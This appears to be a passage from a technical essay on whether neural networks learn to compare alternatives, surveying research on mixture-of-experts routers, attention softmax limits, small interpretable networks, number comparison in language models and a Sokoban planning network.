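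They conclude from this that specialisation comes from how the model organises its hidden states and not from the router. The bound helps explain why frozen routers work, since it holds for random matrices as well as trained ones. But the router still matters, because its matrix determines which differences between hidden states affect the scores. The five trained routers responded most to directions in which real text varies. When the researchers shuffled or reversed the words, the scores became more even.

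### Shared directions and load balancing

Load balancing affects which directions a router responds to. Wang and colleagues write each hidden state as h_i = μ + ξ_i, where μ is the same for every token and ξ_i is what distinguishes token i. The router's scores are then Pμ + Pξ_i. If Pμ were (5, 0, 0, 0), expert 1's score would be 5 higher for every token, and the expert would soon be overloaded. The balancing loss therefore pushes the entries of Pμ toward equality. When they are equal, Pμ changes every score by the same amount and has no effect on top-k.

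Their proof assumes small scores and a router trained only to balance the load, so in a real model they expect the router to weaken the shared direction without removing it. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model trained with a balancing loss, the hidden states of different tokens became more alike in deeper layers, but the tokens' scores did not become more alike after layer 11. The router also responded weakly to the shared direction. Trinity-Mini-Base, which had no balancing loss, showed no sign of this. However, its developers also used a different training algorithm, and its hidden states didn't become more alike with depth, so its routers had less to suppress. The contrast is therefore weak evidence about the effect of balancing.

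### Does routing depend on context?

A hidden state reflects both a token and the text before it, and researchers disagree about which matters more for routing. *OpenMoE* (2024), a paper on an open model of the same name, reports that the token alone largely determines which experts process it. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". Similar words also shared experts, with "can", "will" and "would" going mostly to one and "have", "has" and "had" to another. These preferences appeared very early in training and stayed the same when the developers changed the training data and objective.

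Wang and colleagues found a different pattern in gpt-oss-20b when they placed the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about programming. The two uses shared many experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers. They suggest that OpenMoE had not been trained enough, but they offer no experiment to support this. *OpenMoE* also reports its pattern in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral. It gives a different explanation for this exception, which is that Mixtral's developers probably built it from a trained dense model whose hidden states already reflected meaning.

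Differences between layers could explain part of the disagreement. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues, 2026) used hundreds of versions of the same sorting program written by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which runs eight of 256 experts in each layer. The study compared the experts chosen at corresponding positions in equivalent programs. Where both programs had the same token, they shared roughly seven of their eight experts in the first layer and six in the middle layers. Where the tokens differed, they shared about one in the first layer and three in the middle layers. Two random selections of eight experts would share 0.25 on average.

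Context therefore matters more in the middle layers, though the token still has a large effect there. *OpenMoE* bases its main plots on the third mixture-of-experts layer, which might be early enough to miss this effect. But it also reports no significant differences between layers, so depth can't be the whole explanation unless that check was too coarse. Hayashi and colleagues tested only one model with one programming task.

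If the token alone determined which experts were selected, a lookup table could replace the router. Context-dependent routing requires more computation, but it does not require the network to compare experts, since the earlier layers could use context only to work out that "apple" refers to a company.

An expert is also hard to describe as an option with a single meaning, because it can handle many unrelated kinds of input. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into more interpretable features, and found the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. The paper sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert's 20 features fell into 11 groups on average, compared with about 17 for a random set.

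### Does the router select the best experts?

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested whether other experts would have done better than those the router chose. They collected correct solutions to hard mathematics problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of its 128 experts per layer. At each token, they reran the last mixture-of-experts layer with the router's selection and with 32 alternative sets of eight, generated by adding Gumbel noise to the router's 32 highest scores. They then ranked the sets by the probability each gave to the solution's next token.

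For 79% of tokens, the alternatives gave the token a probability above 90% on average, so the selection hardly mattered. For the hardest 7%, the average was 50% or less. On these tokens, the router's selection was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a random pick. The best alternative raised the probability from 40% to 61% on average. Three other models showed the same overall pattern, though less consistently on easy tokens.

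These figures make the router look worse than it is. On the hardest tokens, its selection ranked among the top ten of the 33 sets 37% of the time, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. Its selection is therefore usually an ordinary one, beaten by an alternative that happens to do better on that token. The researchers could identify that alternative only because they already knew the next token.

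Still, if a router accurately predicted how each set of experts would perform, its choice should rank first more often than a random one. Yoon and colleagues attribute the problem to training, which never measures how the unselected experts would have done. They then retrained only the last layer's router, using comparisons that included unselected experts, and this changed how often two models solved competition problems. The hidden states therefore seem to contain some useful information about which experts to select that the original router didn't use.

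### Routing from one layer to the next

Expert 3 in one layer is unrelated to expert 3 in the next. Labzin and colleagues investigated whether the information routers use nevertheless changes in a regular way from layer to layer. They kept only the directions in h that can change the differences between scores. With 64 experts there are at most 63 of these, because raising every score equally does not change the selection. They then rotated each layer's coordinates so that the same tokens lined up as closely as possible across layers.

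After this alignment, a single linear formula could predict much of the next layer's routing information from the current layer's. Across four models, it explained between 39% and 71% of the variation, which was 79–90% of what separate formulas for each pair of layers could explain. Without the alignment, a single formula explained at most 22%.

General similarity between neighbouring layers can't fully explain this result. The directions in which hidden states vary most were even easier to predict than the routing directions, but much less useful for identifying the selected experts. In Granite, which runs eight of 32 experts, they recovered 80% of the selected experts, compared with 99.9% for the routing directions.

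When the predictions replaced the real routing information in Granite's layers 9 to 13, the model's loss increased by only 0.007, compared with 0.112 without the alignment. However, errors accumulated quickly over longer stretches of layers. Using the same router weights in different layers severely damaged the models.

Much of what determines a layer's selection can thus be predicted before the previous layer's experts have run. This makes it less likely that each layer compares its experts afresh. But the formula leaves at least 29% of the variation unexplained, and the information it carries forward may already include the result of an earlier comparison.

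### Changing how many experts run

The number of experts that run is normally part of the fixed rule, and developers can change it after training. *Elbow-Based MoE Routing* (2026) does this with OLMoE, which has 64 experts in each layer. For each token, the method plots the router's probabilities from highest to lowest and draws a straight line from the first to the last. It then finds the "elbow", the point furthest from this line, and drops the experts after it, never running more than the usual eight.

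In the running example, the sorted probabilities are 0.66, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.004, and the elbow is at the second. So the layer would run only experts 3 and 1, even if it normally ran three experts.

OLMoE kept an average of 7.6 of its eight experts per token and ran 5.3% faster. Its accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point on each of six benchmarks. In another test, replacing the experts beyond the elbow with randomly chosen lower-ranked ones didn't reduce accuracy on MMLU, but replacing those before the elbow did. The researchers conclude that the elbow separates experts that matter from those that don't. However, an average of only 0.4 experts per token lay beyond it, so randomising them would probably do little harm wherever the true boundary was.

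This rule gives some tokens more computation than others. The variation comes from a formula that the researchers added after training, so it isn't evidence that the model learned to work harder on difficult tokens. OLMoE's weights are unchanged, and training always used eight experts.

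## Softmax inside attention

Each attention head in a transformer applies a fixed softmax to learned scores, much as the output layer does. This similarity raises the hardest objection to separating fixed rules from learned comparison. Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so in the corn question a network can relate yellow to grey only through an attention softmax. If using that fixed rule means the result isn't learned, hardly any selection inside a transformer could count as learned.

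The same reasoning would rule out the ReLU network that found the second-largest of three numbers, because a ReLU is a fixed rule too. So containing a fixed operation can't be enough to disqualify a process. But in max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), the weights form the difference a − b, and the ReLU only sets it to zero if it is negative. In attention, the softmax itself relates the scores to one another, which makes attention a harder case.

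### Query, key and value

An attention head has three trained matrices, Q, K and V. At the position that is reading, the head multiplies the current vector by Q to get a query, q. At every position i that it can read from, it multiplies the vector there by K to get a key, k_i, and by V to get a value, v_i. It then computes a score, a weight and an output:

e_i = q · k_i

α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_j exp(e_j)

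y = Σ_i α_i v_i

Most models also divide the scores by the square root of the key's dimension. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their combined output to the residual stream.

In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) constructs an attention head that returns the largest of several stored numbers. Each position holds a vector (z, 0, 1), where z is its number. Q is (0 0 1), which picks out the constant 1, and K and V are both (1 0 0), which picks out z. The score and value for each position therefore both equal its stored number.

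Bollig uses *hard attention*, which gives all the weight to the highest score, so for 4, 9 and 2 the head returns exactly 9. With softmax, the weights are about 0.007, 0.992 and 0.001, and the head returns 8.96.

The matrices determine which vectors the head weights most and what it copies from them. If Q is (0 0 −1), the scores become −4, −9 and −2, and the same softmax returns about 2.24, close to the smallest number. If instead the second entry of each vector holds a label, 1, 3 and 7, and V is (0 1 0), the head with the original Q returns 2.99, close to 3, the label of the largest number. But on 8.9, 9 and 2 it returns 2.05, which is not one of the labels. Softmax blends values, and it approximates a selection only when one score is much higher than the rest.

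The competition between the numbers comes from the softmax, which is part of the architecture. Before the softmax, each number is scored independently, so the score for the number 4 depends only on the query and that number. If the head divided each score by the number of items instead of applying the softmax, the output would be (16 + 81 + 4)/3, or about 33.7, and each number would contribute the same amount whatever the others were. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports the effect of this replacement in a small trained model that had to fetch a token from a fixed distance. Narrow versions without softmax could not pick out the right token. Wider ones learned the distances in their training data but made errors at other distances.

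Bollig then builds a network that marks the position of the largest number. For 4, 9 and 2, the attention layer writes the maximum into the empty second entry, giving (4, 9, 1), (9, 9, 1) and (2, 9, 1). A feedforward network then uses ordinary weights and activation functions to check at each position whether the first two entries match, and the final output is 0, 1, 0. The softmax, here in its hard version, only supplies the maximum for this comparison.

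Another example uses the same parts to test whether a list is in ascending order. Each position now attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a mismatch means a larger number came earlier. A second attention layer gathers the mismatches, and the network rejects 4, 9, 2 because the final 2 follows a larger number.

Bollig chose all these weights by hand, so they show what a transformer can compute, not what training produces. They also depend on hard attention. With softmax, the check would compare 9 with 8.96 and fail unless it allowed some tolerance. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) proves that a different hard-attention construction still works with softmax, but only for inputs up to a certain length.

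### Trained heads that find the largest of four numbers

Training can produce a very similar head. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head and no multilayer perceptron. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

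The researchers then worked out from the weights how the models did it. The attention score rose by about 1.24 for each step up in the number, regardless of the number at the reading position, so each number received about 3.4 times the weight of the one below it. The order of the numbers hardly mattered. The head then copied the number it attended to by raising that number's logit well above the rest. Copying was unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and only about 0.01% of sequences have all four numbers that small.

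This slope is just steep enough for the task. In the list 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 receives 53% of the weight and the three 39s share 47%, so a head that copied perfectly would still give 40 the highest score. With a fourth 39, the 39s would together receive 54% and score higher than 40. The head adds up the weight on each number, which gives the same answer as comparing their sizes only when the list is short.

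Gross and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove lower bounds on the model's accuracy. Checking every possible input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that treats the scoring and the copying separately takes about 2²⁵ and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. The account is good but incomplete. Proofs that rely more heavily on it guarantee about 70% at most, because they must allow for the worst case in whatever it leaves out.

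These models apply two fixed rules in sequence. The softmax relates the four scores, and an argmax over the logits then produces the answer.

Attention heads may pass on little information about positions other than the highest-scoring one. *InfoFlow* (2026) reports that training two-layer transformers made it easier to recover which position had the highest attention score, but errors in recovering the second-highest position were about as large as in untrained models. A later layer that needed the second-largest number would probably have to get it another way, such as through a second head.

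### Loss of sharpness in long lists

Greedy decoding finds the largest of a thousand logits as reliably as the largest of three, but an attention head is less reliable on longer lists because softmax gives every item some weight and the small weights add up. In the first example, suppose the list contains one 9 and the other numbers are all 4. With three numbers, the 9 gets 99% of the weight. With 150, it gets about half, and the head returns 6.5. With 1,000, it gets 13%, and the head returns 4.65, even though the 9 still has the highest score.

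Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this must eventually happen in any ordinary transformer with a fixed vocabulary. Its scores always lie between some minimum m and maximum M. The numerator of a softmax weight is at most exp(M), and the denominator is at least n · exp(m), so

α_i ≤ exp(M − m) / n

and every weight shrinks toward zero as the number of items, n, grows. When the researchers ran Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a file of about 4,000 tokens, the difference between the highest and lowest score averaged 5.69 across heads. At that spread, no token out of 4,000 can receive more than about 7% of the weight. The widest spread was 14.78, which is enough for a sharp choice at this length.

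They also trained a single attention head to name the class of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a priority and one of ten classes, and the training sets had up to 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, barely above chance. Lowering the softmax temperature when the weights were spread out raised the last figure only to 14.0%. A temperature of zero wouldn't solve the problem either, because in large sets the right item does not always have the highest score.

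Later work has found partial remedies. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models on nearly the same task and rescaled the attention head's output after the averaging. This raised accuracy, and it helped more when there were more items. Rescaling doesn't change the attention weights, but it enlarges the weak signal that remains in the average.

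Another approach multiplies all the scores by a factor β that grows with n. In the list of 4s, the competitors' combined weight relative to the 9 is (n − 1) · exp(−5β), which stays small if β grows in proportion to log n. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) identifies log n as the critical rate in a simplified model. If β grows more slowly, all tokens become alike, and if it grows faster, they stop exchanging information. According to *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026), the right rate depends on how many competitors score close to the maximum, which explains why earlier analyses disagreed.

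Designers can also replace softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies α-entmax, an alternative that can give low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero. Rounding sometimes has the same effect. In a construction from *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), the highest score exceeds every other by at least 256, so the computer rounds all the other weights to zero and returns the top-scoring item's value exactly, at any length. The average spread in Gemma was far below 256.

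Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the clearest sign that the scores and the softmax can fail separately, in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a small language model to name the document in its prompt that best answers a query. With 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, it was right only 0.2% of the time on a set of web-search questions. As the collection grew, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Yet individual heads still gave the right document the highest score more often than the model named it. Scaling the scores with the logarithm of the number of documents, and limiting attention to fewer documents, raised accuracy to 20.0%, about the same as a conventional search model. The heads' rankings also became worse in larger collections, so the softmax was not the only problem.

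### Three criteria for attention, routers and the output layer

If routing does not count as learned comparison because no trained weights relate the scores to one another, then neither does attention. The definition alone doesn't distinguish the two, so it helps to ask whether the scores represent the value of alternatives, whether training caused those alternatives to be compared, and whether the network uses the result in further computation.

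| Selection | Scores stand for worth | Training arranged the meeting | Result feeds further computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer with greedy decoding | Yes, as continuations of the text | No | Not within the same run |
| Router with top-k | Partly | No | Yes |
| Head that fetches the token two places back | No | Partly | Yes |
| Head in the max-of-four models | Yes | Partly | Only the output layer |
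| Bollig's argmax network, had training produced it | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A router's scores get only "partly" because they mix a prediction of usefulness with the need to keep all the experts busy. The second question is the least precise. Designers decide that every token in the vocabulary enters the final argmax and every expert in a layer enters the top-k, whatever the input. They also decide which positions enter an attention softmax, but training determines what those positions hold and which score high enough to matter. A large model could learn to store four answers at four positions and rank them by quality in one head, or it could learn to keep them from ever competing. Gross and colleagues' models had less freedom because they had a single head and no input except the four numbers.

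Attention can therefore come closer to learned comparison than the output layer or a router, and one can exclude greedy decoding without excluding everything inside a transformer. But the argument for excluding the output layer does need correcting in light of the objection, because a fixed softmax is not by itself a good reason to exclude it. Better reasons are that designers chose its list of alternatives and that nothing in the same run uses the result.

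Reasonable people can still disagree about whether the selection in the max-of-four models is learned. A strict reader would say that each score depends on one number, that a fixed rule does the rest, and that moving this rule from the end of the network to the middle does not make it learned. This reader would count only something like Bollig's equality check. A more lenient reader would reply that training made the head compare the numbers by size and taught the network to use the result. Both would accept the same description of the head, so no experiment on it could settle their disagreement. The lenient view seems better when later layers depend on the result, as they would in the argmax network. The max-of-four head is a borderline case because only an output layer follows it.

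People could disagree about routers in a similar way. Top-k determines which weights run next, which arguably matters more than changing an average. Someone who cares mostly about the third question could rank a router above the max-of-four head, even though a router selects among computations rather than answers.

### High attention weight

A high attention weight shows that a head fetched information from a position, not that it evaluated the options. A head that always reads the token two places back may give it nearly all the weight, whatever the token is. In the first example, setting V to zero makes the head's output zero but leaves 99% of the weight on the 9. *SSA* (2025) warns that attention can also collapse onto one token because its input is large in magnitude, whether or not the token is relevant to the task. Some models also have attention sinks, which absorb weight that a head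 has no other use for, as Gollapudi and colleagues note.

Suppose a head at the last position puts most of its weight on "yellow" in the corn question. The head may be ranking the four colours by how well they fit the question, or it may only be collecting the result from an earlier layer that checked each colour separately. The weights would look the same in both cases. The max-of-four models provide much better evidence of ranking than a few high weights, because Gross and colleagues showed that the score rises steadily with the number across the whole range.

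## Networks in which a learned comparison has been found

In the max-of-four models, the attention softmax related the numbers to one another. Researchers have found other networks in which trained weights do this, usually by subtracting one alternative's value from another's. The best evidence comes from tiny networks that rank numbers, a language model that names the larger of two numbers, and a network that plans routes in a puzzle game.

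### Tiny networks that find the second-largest number

The AlgZoo networks that look for the second-largest number are recurrent, which means that they read the numbers one at a time and update a hidden state after each. The smallest reads two numbers and has two hidden neurons and 10 weights. After analysing the trained weights, the Alignment Research Center, or ARC, built a tidier version by hand. When a number x arrives, its two neurons change as follows:

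h_1 ← ReLU(−h_1 + h_2 + x)

h_2 ← ReLU(h_1 − h_2 − x)

After the second number, the logits are h_1 − h_2 for position 1 and h_2 − h_1 for position 2.

On the input (3, 5), the hidden state starts at (0, 0). The 3 changes it to (3, 0), because the ReLU replaces −3 with zero. When the 5 arrives, the first neuron becomes −3 + 5 = 2, and the ReLU replaces the second neuron's 3 − 5 = −2 with zero. The hidden state is then (2, 0) and the logits are (2, −2). The argmax returns position 1, which holds the 3, the second-largest of the two numbers. On (5, 3), the hidden state ends at (0, 2) and the logits are (−2, 2).

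The input (10, 12) also produces (2, 0). By the output layer, only the difference between the two numbers remains, stored in the neuron that raises the logit of the smaller number's position. The weights of −1 and +1 do the subtraction, and the argmax depends only on the sign of the result.

The task does not require any of this. With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller, so a network that set each logit to −x_i would make the same choices whenever the two numbers differ.

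The trained network works in nearly the same way. ARC showed that the difference between its logits always has the form a_0x_0 − a_1x_1, where x_0 and x_1 are the two numbers and a_0 and a_1 are positive. These coefficients take different values in six regions of the input space. In four of the regions, any mismatch between them favours the correct answer. In the other two they have to be equal, and training made them equal to within about one part in 2¹¹. The remaining mismatch implies an error rate of 1/(2π × 2¹¹), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

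ARC's analysis is better evidence than a patching experiment, which tests a network only on particular inputs, could give. It covers all inputs and correctly predicts how often the network fails.

With three numbers, a network's accuracy alone can show that the numbers interact. If the network scores each number independently, the third number cannot affect which of the other two scores higher. For any pair, the network therefore fails either whenever the third number is larger than both or whenever it is smaller than both. If the numbers are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, the less likely of these two cases has an average probability of 1/6. The three pairs therefore produce at least half a failure per input on average. Each input can have at most two failures, so at least a quarter of the answers are wrong.

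Independent scoring therefore cannot exceed 75% on this task. AlgZoo's three-number network, which has 32 weights, reaches 98.5%. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network too, and used what it learned to build a version by hand that reaches 99.99%.

A larger network, with 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Two of its neurons, here called r and s, keep a running record of the largest number so far. They approximately follow these rules:

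r ← ReLU(r + s)

s ← ReLU(x − r − s)

Suppose the first three numbers are 4, 9 and 2. After the 4, r is 0 and s is 4. After the 9, r is 4 and s is 5, because 9 is 5 more than the previous largest number. After the 2, r is 9 and s is 0, because 2 is not larger than 9. The sum r + s is always the largest number so far, or zero if all the numbers so far are negative.

This network meets the definition of a learned comparison more fully than the two-number network does. It compares each new number with the stored record, and the result determines what it stores for comparison with the next number. In the two-number network, only the output layer uses the result.

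Three more neurons compute what ARC calls leave-one-out maxima. Each holds the largest number so far, sometimes with one number left out, minus the latest number. After 4, 9 and 2, the neuron that leaves nothing out holds 9 − 2 = 7. The one that leaves out the 4 also holds 7, but the one that leaves out the 9 holds 4 − 2 = 2. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the second-largest then becomes the maximum. A complete set of these values would therefore be enough to solve the task. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten and reaches 99% accuracy.

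However, the hand-built network needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network can't be an exact copy. ARC has explained five of the 16, and most of the others have dense connections that are harder to interpret. The explanation also relies on approximations whose errors ARC has not accounted for. ARC cannot yet derive the 95.3% figure from the weights as efficiently as it could estimate the figure by testing the network on random inputs. The running record is a clear case of comparison, but it is unknown how much of the network's accuracy depends on it.

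### Number comparison in language models

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) made an early attempt to find a comparison in a language model, using GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, they gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible next token is any number above 32. On average, the total probability the model assigned to valid years was 82 percentage points higher than the total for invalid ones.

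The researchers patched in activations from the same sentences with the start year changed to end in 01. They found that several attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the multilayer perceptrons of the last four layers use it to raise the scores of later years. When only these components received the original sentence and the rest of the model received the altered one, the gap was still 73 points. When the researchers swapped the two inputs, the gap fell to −37, meaning the model favoured invalid years.

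Each neuron raises or lowers a fixed pattern of years by an amount that depends on the start year. The patterns add up to roughly the right answer, though no single neuron computes "greater than". Hanna and colleagues could not rule out that the perceptrons work as a lookup table, with a memorised list of later years for each start year. The model's mistakes give this some support, since it also predicted later years after "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where it should have predicted earlier ones.

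Another reason the circuit falls short of a learned comparison between alternatives is that it compares each possible end year with the start year, not with the other end years. Within a given sentence, it therefore scores each end year independently. For example, the model can raise the logit of 40 because 40 is above 32, without comparing 40 with 50.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a task in which both alternatives are in the prompt. They showed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, one worked example and then a sentence such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model completed it correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers, in either order. They describe the computation in five steps:

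1. By layer 13, the state at each number's position encodes the size of that number along a single direction.
2. In layer 14, an attention head copies the size of the first number to the second number's position and adds it along a separate direction. The state there now contains both sizes.
3. Neurons in the same layer's multilayer perceptron make local comparisons. Some respond only when the numbers fall within a certain range, and others show which number is larger within such a range.
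4. Neurons in the perceptron of layer 15 combine these into a comparison that works for all two-digit numbers. Each is positive when the second number is larger and negative when the first is. Several of them write the result along one direction in the residual stream.
5. Later layers use this result to produce the winning number.

If y_1 and y_2 are the two numbers, the important part of the state after the second step is

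x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)

where v_1 and v_2 are the two directions and f_1 and f_2 convert each number into a distance along its direction. The directions are almost perpendicular, so the network can change either size without much affecting the other.

Attention plays a different role here than in the max-of-four models. The head in layer 14 reads from the first number's position whatever the number is, so its softmax does not compare sizes. The perceptrons' trained weights compare them afterwards.

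To test this account, the researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed in one number. For example, they saved the first number's size from a prompt with 99 and 61, then patched it into a prompt with 12 and 61. The patch changed the model's answer from 61 to 12, not to 99. It had changed which position the model selected, and the model then produced the number at that position in the patched prompt.

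That result alone does not show a comparison, because making 12 seem as large as 99 would also make it win under independent scoring. The patches at later stages are more informative. This table gives the percentage of 400 test prompts on which each patch made the model switch to the number in the new winning position, judged by the first digit of its answer:

| Patched activation | First number differs | Second number differs |
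|---|---|---|
| First number's size, at its own position | 94.0 | not tested |
| Whole state at the first number's position | 7.2 | not tested |
| Second number's size, at its own position | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| Whole state at the second number's position | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Both sizes, after the head has copied the first | 81.0 | 94.8 |
| Result of the comparison, after layer 15 | 100.0 | 65.5 |

The last row is the best evidence. The researchers found the result direction using pairs of prompts in which only the first number differed, but patching it also changed the answer in 65.5% of cases where only the second number differed. If the direction had encoded only the first number's size, its value would have been the same in both prompts and patching it would have done nothing. The direction must therefore depend on both numbers, and the model uses it to produce its answer.

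The first two rows are harder to explain. Replacing one direction at the first number's position almost always worked, but replacing the entire state there, including that direction, almost never did. The researchers found the direction by training it on 128 examples to change the answer. They acknowledge that this method can exploit shortcuts, so it may exaggerate how much the model normally relies on that direction. The result for the second number is more convincing because they used the direction in which the states varied most, which they had not trained to affect the answer.

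Hindupur and colleagues also looked for the neurons responsible. Of the 37,888 perceptron neurons in layers 14 and 15, 12 (six in each layer) seemed important whichever number differed. When the researchers patched both sizes but held these 12 neurons at their old values, the patch changed the answer much less often, so its effect passes largely through them. The researchers don't claim that the model needs these neurons, because other parts might take over if they were missing.

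The test numbers always differed by at least 10 and had different first digits, so the patching results provide little evidence about close pairs such as 48 and 49.

Given three numbers, the model seems to keep a record like the one in AlgZoo's 432-weight network. At the second number, it computes whether that number is larger than the first, and at the third, whether that number is the largest of all. For 40, 70 and 20, the answers are yes and no. For 40, 70 and 90, they are yes and yes. The maximum is the last number with a yes, or the first number if both answers are no.

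A head in layer 20 then attends mostly to the position of the largest number. The researchers suggest that the model searches for the most recent yes, but they leave the details of this step to future work. The evidence is also weaker than for two numbers. Patches changed the model's answer too rarely to be useful, so the researchers measured how far the logits moved instead.

### Competing routes in a Sokoban network

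In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push can make a level impossible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a search program. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

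Its hidden state consists of 96 channels, each of which is a grid of numbers laid out like the level. Many channels have a simple meaning. For example, a strong activation at a square in a "box-right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square. The researchers classed 59 of the 96 as path channels, which together store the planned routes of the boxes and the player.

Two experiments support this reading. In the first, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels that the network solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels. In the second, they edited the box and player channels to represent a different move, and the network made that move 88% of the time.

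The network builds its routes with convolutional kernels, which are small grids of trained weights that pass activation between neighbouring squares. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Walls produce negative activation, which stops routes from growing through them.

Sometimes a box can take two routes, for instance down and then right, or right and then down. The box-down and box-right channels are then both active at the box's square. The kernels connecting these channels have negative weights, so each direction suppresses the others, while positive weights let each direction reinforce itself. In this winner-take-all process, the stronger direction soon shuts off the weaker one.

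A simplified example with invented weights shows how this works. Suppose that at each step, a direction's new activation is 1.5 times its old activation, minus the other direction's old activation, with the result limited to between 0 and 1. If down starts at 0.6 and right at 0.5, they become 0.4 and 0.15, then 0.45 and 0, and two steps later 1 and 0, so only the direction that started slightly ahead is still active. Without the subtraction, they become 0.9 and 0.75, and then both reach 1.

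Taufeeque and colleagues tested the real network in much the same way. They designed a level with two equally good routes. Normally, both routes were active at first, but one was slightly stronger and eliminated the other within a couple of moves. When they zeroed the kernels connecting the box-down and box-right channels, both routes stayed active.

This process has almost the same effect as an argmax, but the network learned it in training. Over the first 10 million steps, the average weights within and between directions were close to zero. The winner-take-all pattern had fully formed by about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the two billion steps of training. The network also uses a fixed function, the sigmoid, much as AlgZoo's networks use the ReLU, but the trained weights determine which directions suppress each other and by how much. The average weights are also biased towards down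 over right when two routes are otherwise equal.

The outcome affects later computation because the network uses the planned pushes to plan the player's route. The outcome can also change as the network processes a level further. In one example, the network extended a route upward from a junction because that direction was stronger, but the route later reached a wall. Negative activation spread back from the wall to the junction and weakened this route until an alternative replaced it. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall.

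The researchers removed the winner-take-all kernels on only one level, which they had designed for the purpose, and they do not report how many levels the network solves without those kernels. The 57.6% drop came from a different intervention, erasing stored routes. It is also unclear how much the network's success depends on choosing between the routes before the output layer, because an output layer that picks the highest-scoring move would still produce a move if both routes stayed active.

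The researchers examined the kernels' weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points, but did not repeat the removal experiment. They report the winner-take-all pattern in all four, although in an appendix they claim it only for "most networks". The results suggest that training tends to produce the same structure, at least in this architecture and this game.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer and settles whether such networks can exist. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues for a 2026 conference, calls it a "concrete example". The network does construct and discard plans, and its designers did not program it to do so. But it is doubtful whether the network has an explicitly represented objective, which the 2019 definition of an optimizer requires.

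The researchers compare the activations in the path channels to a value function, an estimate of how much reward an action will bring. The slides use the weaker phrase "sort of a value function". Training penalised every move, so a true estimate of reward should be higher for short routes, but the activations do not measure length. The network usually selects short routes only because they connect a box to its target sooner.

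In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route instead started three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

The network therefore compares routes by the strength of their activations, which usually but not always agrees with the reward it was trained on. It can reasonably be called a mesa-optimizer if activation strength counts as an objective, but probably not if the term requires scoring complete plans against a stated goal. The evidence for a learned comparison is the same either way, because the kernels subtract one direction's activation from another's.

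The researchers could not interpret 21 of the network's channels, and they do not know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Small changes to a level, such as moving the player by one square, sometimes change the network's plan even though they should not matter.

### Candidate answers and candidate rhymes

The Sokoban network compares moves it might make, whereas Qwen compared the sizes of numbers given in the prompt. If the prompt had asked for the smaller of 60 and 10, a network could have made the same comparison, found that 60 was larger, and answered 10. A later step turns the result of the comparison into an answer, so comparing the numbers' sizes is different from judging which number would be the better answer.

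Most questions people ask language models don't include a numerical value for each alternative. To compare two possible replies to a request for advice, a network would first have to represent both replies and estimate how good each is. The Qwen experiments show that a language model's weights can compare two quantities once the model has them, but they don't show that it ever compares its own candidate replies this way.

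Rhyming poems come closer, because the model has to supply the alternatives itself. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experimenters prompted the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote that line, its activations represented two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". When the experimenters suppressed the features for "rabbit", the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead.

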